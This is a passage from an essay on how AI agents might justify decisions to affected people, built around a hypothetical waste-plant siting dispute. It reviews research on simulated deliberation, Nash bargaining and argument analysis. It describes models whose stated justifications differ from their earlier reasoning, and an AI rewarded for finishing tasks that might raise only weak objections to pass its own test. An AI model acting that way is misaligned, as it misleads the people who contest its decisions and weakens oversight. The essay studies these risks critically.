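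A comparison with real people is less encouraging. In 2017 a panel of South Koreans took part in a deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, answering surveys before and after they discussed the issue. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) put language-model agents, built from real respondents' answers to the first survey, through the same process. The agents failed to match even that first survey, and they discounted arguments that seemed to come from their peers. They replied to one another and often changed their positions, but when they could not see what the others said, the final balance of opinion was nearly the same, on average, in five of the six models. An AI that stages an imaginary hearing between the two valleys could likewise produce a lively transcript in which the speakers' arguments have little effect on one another.

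Models can also misjudge how much groups differ. In *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025), three versions of GPT-3.5 produced the significant gap that the researchers expected between men's and women's views on abortion, but also a smaller gap on a topic where the researchers expected none. GPT-4, Llama 3 and a Mistral model produced no significant gap on either topic. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

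Even a model that predicted average opinion perfectly could fail at this step. If three of the 30 southerners have asthma, a simulation of the typical southerner will leave out their objection, which may be the strongest one to the southern site. A proper test would have a model list objections before a real planning hearing, then compare the list with what people said there. None of these experiments did that, and no published study appears to have.

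### Comparing the objections

Since adding up the losses and comparing them one by one favour different sites here, the AI needs a rule. Levine and colleagues suggest a third one, from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. For each arrangement x, the AI multiplies everyone's gains together,

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x),

where Δuᵢ(x) is what person i gains compared with having no agreement. The best arrangement has the largest product. The rule favours people who would otherwise gain little, because raising someone's gain from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 increases it by only a ninth.

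To apply this rule to the waste plant, the AI must know how bad it would be to have no plant. Suppose uncollected waste would be equally bad for everyone in both valleys.

| Cost to each person of having no plant | Product for the north site | Product for the south site | Better site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4¹⁰⁰ × 6³⁰ | 6¹⁰⁰ × 1³⁰ | North |
| 10 | 8¹⁰⁰ × 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ × 5³⁰ | South |

The harm a plant would do in each valley is the same in both rows, and nobody proposes going without a plant. The AI's estimate of how bad it would be to have no plant still decides where the plant goes.

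Bargaining also favours people who can manage without a deal. If the northerners could afford to dispose of their own waste, a plant in their valley would leave them worse off than no agreement, so no bargain would put it there. A real negotiation may go that way, but the southerners have little reason to accept that as a justification. Levine and colleagues say one could replace mutual benefit with a different ideal, such as what nobody could reasonably reject. *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, by two of their co-authors, Gabriel and Franklin, proposes a version centred on impartial deliberation. This seems closer to what a duty of justification requires, since what people are owed shouldn't depend on how well they could do without everyone else.

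### Saving effort on ordinary decisions

An AI agent cannot go through all this before every email it sends. Levine and colleagues therefore arrange the possible methods by cost, from real negotiation through simulated negotiation to rules that store the results of earlier agreements. The agent should choose the method m with the highest expected value of

Δu₁(xₘ) × … × Δuₙ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ),

where xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to and C is the cost of using the method. Simulating a negotiation is worth the effort only if it is likely to improve the result by more than it costs.

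They present this formula as only one way of making the idea precise, and oddly, the amount of computing it justifies depends on the units of measurement. If ten people each gain 3 units, the product is 59,049, which would justify a great deal of computing. If the units are six times as large, each person gains 0.5 and the product is about 0.001. The costs have shrunk only sixfold, so the formula now justifies hardly any computing. Taking the tenth root of the product would avoid this, because the result would be in the same units as the cost.

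To illustrate the approach, Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, half of them easy and half hard, and decided the correct answers themselves. In one case, the agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. Breaking the rule would benefit only the rule-breaker in the easy cases, but in the hard ones it would also benefit the person the rule protects, who would presumably agree to it.

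Four models were tested with different instructions. Models told to follow rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake fell in between.

Models told to simulate a negotiation unsurprisingly scored highest, since the correct answers to the hard cases were the ones a simulated negotiation would reach. The experiment shows that models can reason this way when asked, but not that real collaborators would have agreed to let anyone open their files. An agent can also choose the wrong method. If it mistakes an unusual case for an ordinary one, it will apply a rule and never consider the objections that would have revealed the mistake.

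### Recording the reasons

Anyone who contests the decision needs to know why the AI made it, so the AI must report its reasons accurately. There is some evidence that current models often don't.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clear answer. Each model gave a verdict and a justification. A judge model identified the type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and asked the standard critical questions for that type. The model under test answered, and two judge models scored its answers on whether the claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. Henselmans and colleagues also applied the procedure to the reasoning each model produced before its verdict, where that reasoning was available.

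The models generally defended themselves well. When they failed, they mostly gave insufficient reasons, and failures were associated with hedging rather than with the length of the answer. But on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model that could be compared justified its choice with a different type of argument from the one in its earlier reasoning. This need not be dishonest, since people often have several reasons for a decision and mention only one. It is still a problem for a southerner who contests the choice of site, because she could refute the published argument without addressing the one that led to the decision.

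Publishing the earlier reasoning as well would help only partly. Henselmans and colleagues cite findings that a model's written reasoning can leave out biases that affected its answer. Companies also increasingly withhold this reasoning. GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning only in encrypted form, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned summaries.

Sometimes the AI is never told the reasons for an instruction. Anthropic wants Claude to follow an operator's unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, as when an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude can tell a passenger that it can't discuss the weather, but it can't say why. The missing explanation hardly matters here, and Anthropic wants Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases. If a waste authority rules out the northern site without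 explanation, the AI should record that the authority did this, so that the southerners know whom to ask for the reason.

The record would be even more useful if it included what would change the decision. Suppose the AI adds up the losses and recommends the south, but would have recommended the north if each southerner stood to lose more than about 6.7 units instead of 5. A southerner who knows this can see what she would have to show to change the recommendation.

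### A judge in its own case

By the time it makes its recommendation, the AI may have written the southerners' objections, answered them and judged its own answers. Even an unbiased AI will miss some objections. Suppose it misses one serious objection in ten. If an independent reviewer also misses one in ten, only about one in a hundred will be missed by both. But another copy of the same model would tend to miss the same objections, so both might still miss close to one in ten.

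Bias would make this worse. If developers reward an AI for finishing tasks, it does better when its plans pass the test, and the easiest way to pass is to raise weak objections. It might list the southerners' complaint about the view but omit their asthma. Training it to write justifications that a judge approves could just make it better at winning approval.

The experiment by Henselmans and colleagues has a version of this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the critical questions and scored the answers together with GPT-5.4, although both were among the nine models under test. The two judges agreed 89.6 percent of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people reviewed their disagreements. This gives some protection against one judge's quirks, but not against blind spots that both share. The dilemmas also tested general moral reasoning rather than the ability to answer particular people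 with something to lose, so a model could do well without being able to offer a justification that a southerner could accept.

Levine and colleagues suggest having separate AI debaters represent the different stakeholders and a committee of people accept or reject the bargain they reach. This is an improvement because the southerners' debater would have the job of finding the best case against the southern site. But if the debaters were all copies of one model, none of them might know about the school. Developers could also use the accepted bargains to train later models, but then a committee's mistake would affect many later decisions. Henselmans and colleagues add that researchers have shown debate to work on questions with known answers, such as those in mathematics and reading comprehension, whereas disputes about where to put a waste plant have no known answers.

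### Objections from outside

Hearing from the southerners would give the AI facts it lacks, and their mistakes would differ from its own. They could also volunteer to have the plant, which no simulation of them has the authority to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that if developers train an AI system on the judgements of people who are mostly insensitive to some kind of discrimination, the system will be insensitive to it too. They suggest choosing people whom the harm would affect most directly, who also tend to know more about it. They also think that better technology will not be enough without political institutions through which people can negotiate the standards.

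An objection is of little use if the AI can go ahead regardless. Anthropic wants Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its own ethical judgement, even when it is confident in its reasoning. An AI built this way would stop when someone with the authority to do so told it to, even if its own test had approved the plan. But a southerner without that authority would still have to persuade someone who has it to act.

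She may also be unable to follow the AI's reasoning. Suppose it recommends the south because a groundwater model predicts that a northern plant would poison a reservoir, and the model is far too complicated for anyone in the valley to check. The AI could give her a simpler explanation, but even if she found it convincing, that would not show much. Henselmans and colleagues cite evidence that leading AI systems are now more persuasive than expert human debaters who have prepared and have an incentive to win.

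A reviewer can run some tests without following the AI's reasoning. She could swap the names of the two valleys, leave the other facts alone, and run the AI again. If it had recommended the south because of the groundwater, it should now recommend the valley called "north". If it still recommends "south", something other than the facts is influencing it. The test would expose favouritism towards one valley but not an error that affects both, such as ignoring what lorries do to people with asthma.

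The authority could also refuse to act on any recommendation that the residents, or an expert they choose, cannot check. This rule would be reasonable for a plant that will stand for forty years, but the delay could do harm if the AI was right about the reservoir. The expert would probably need an AI to check the groundwater model, preferably one from another developer. If the reasons are good, the decision could pass Scanlon's test, but Habermas and Forst would want more, because a southerner who relies on the expert has good grounds for trusting the conclusion but could not explain it to her neighbours.
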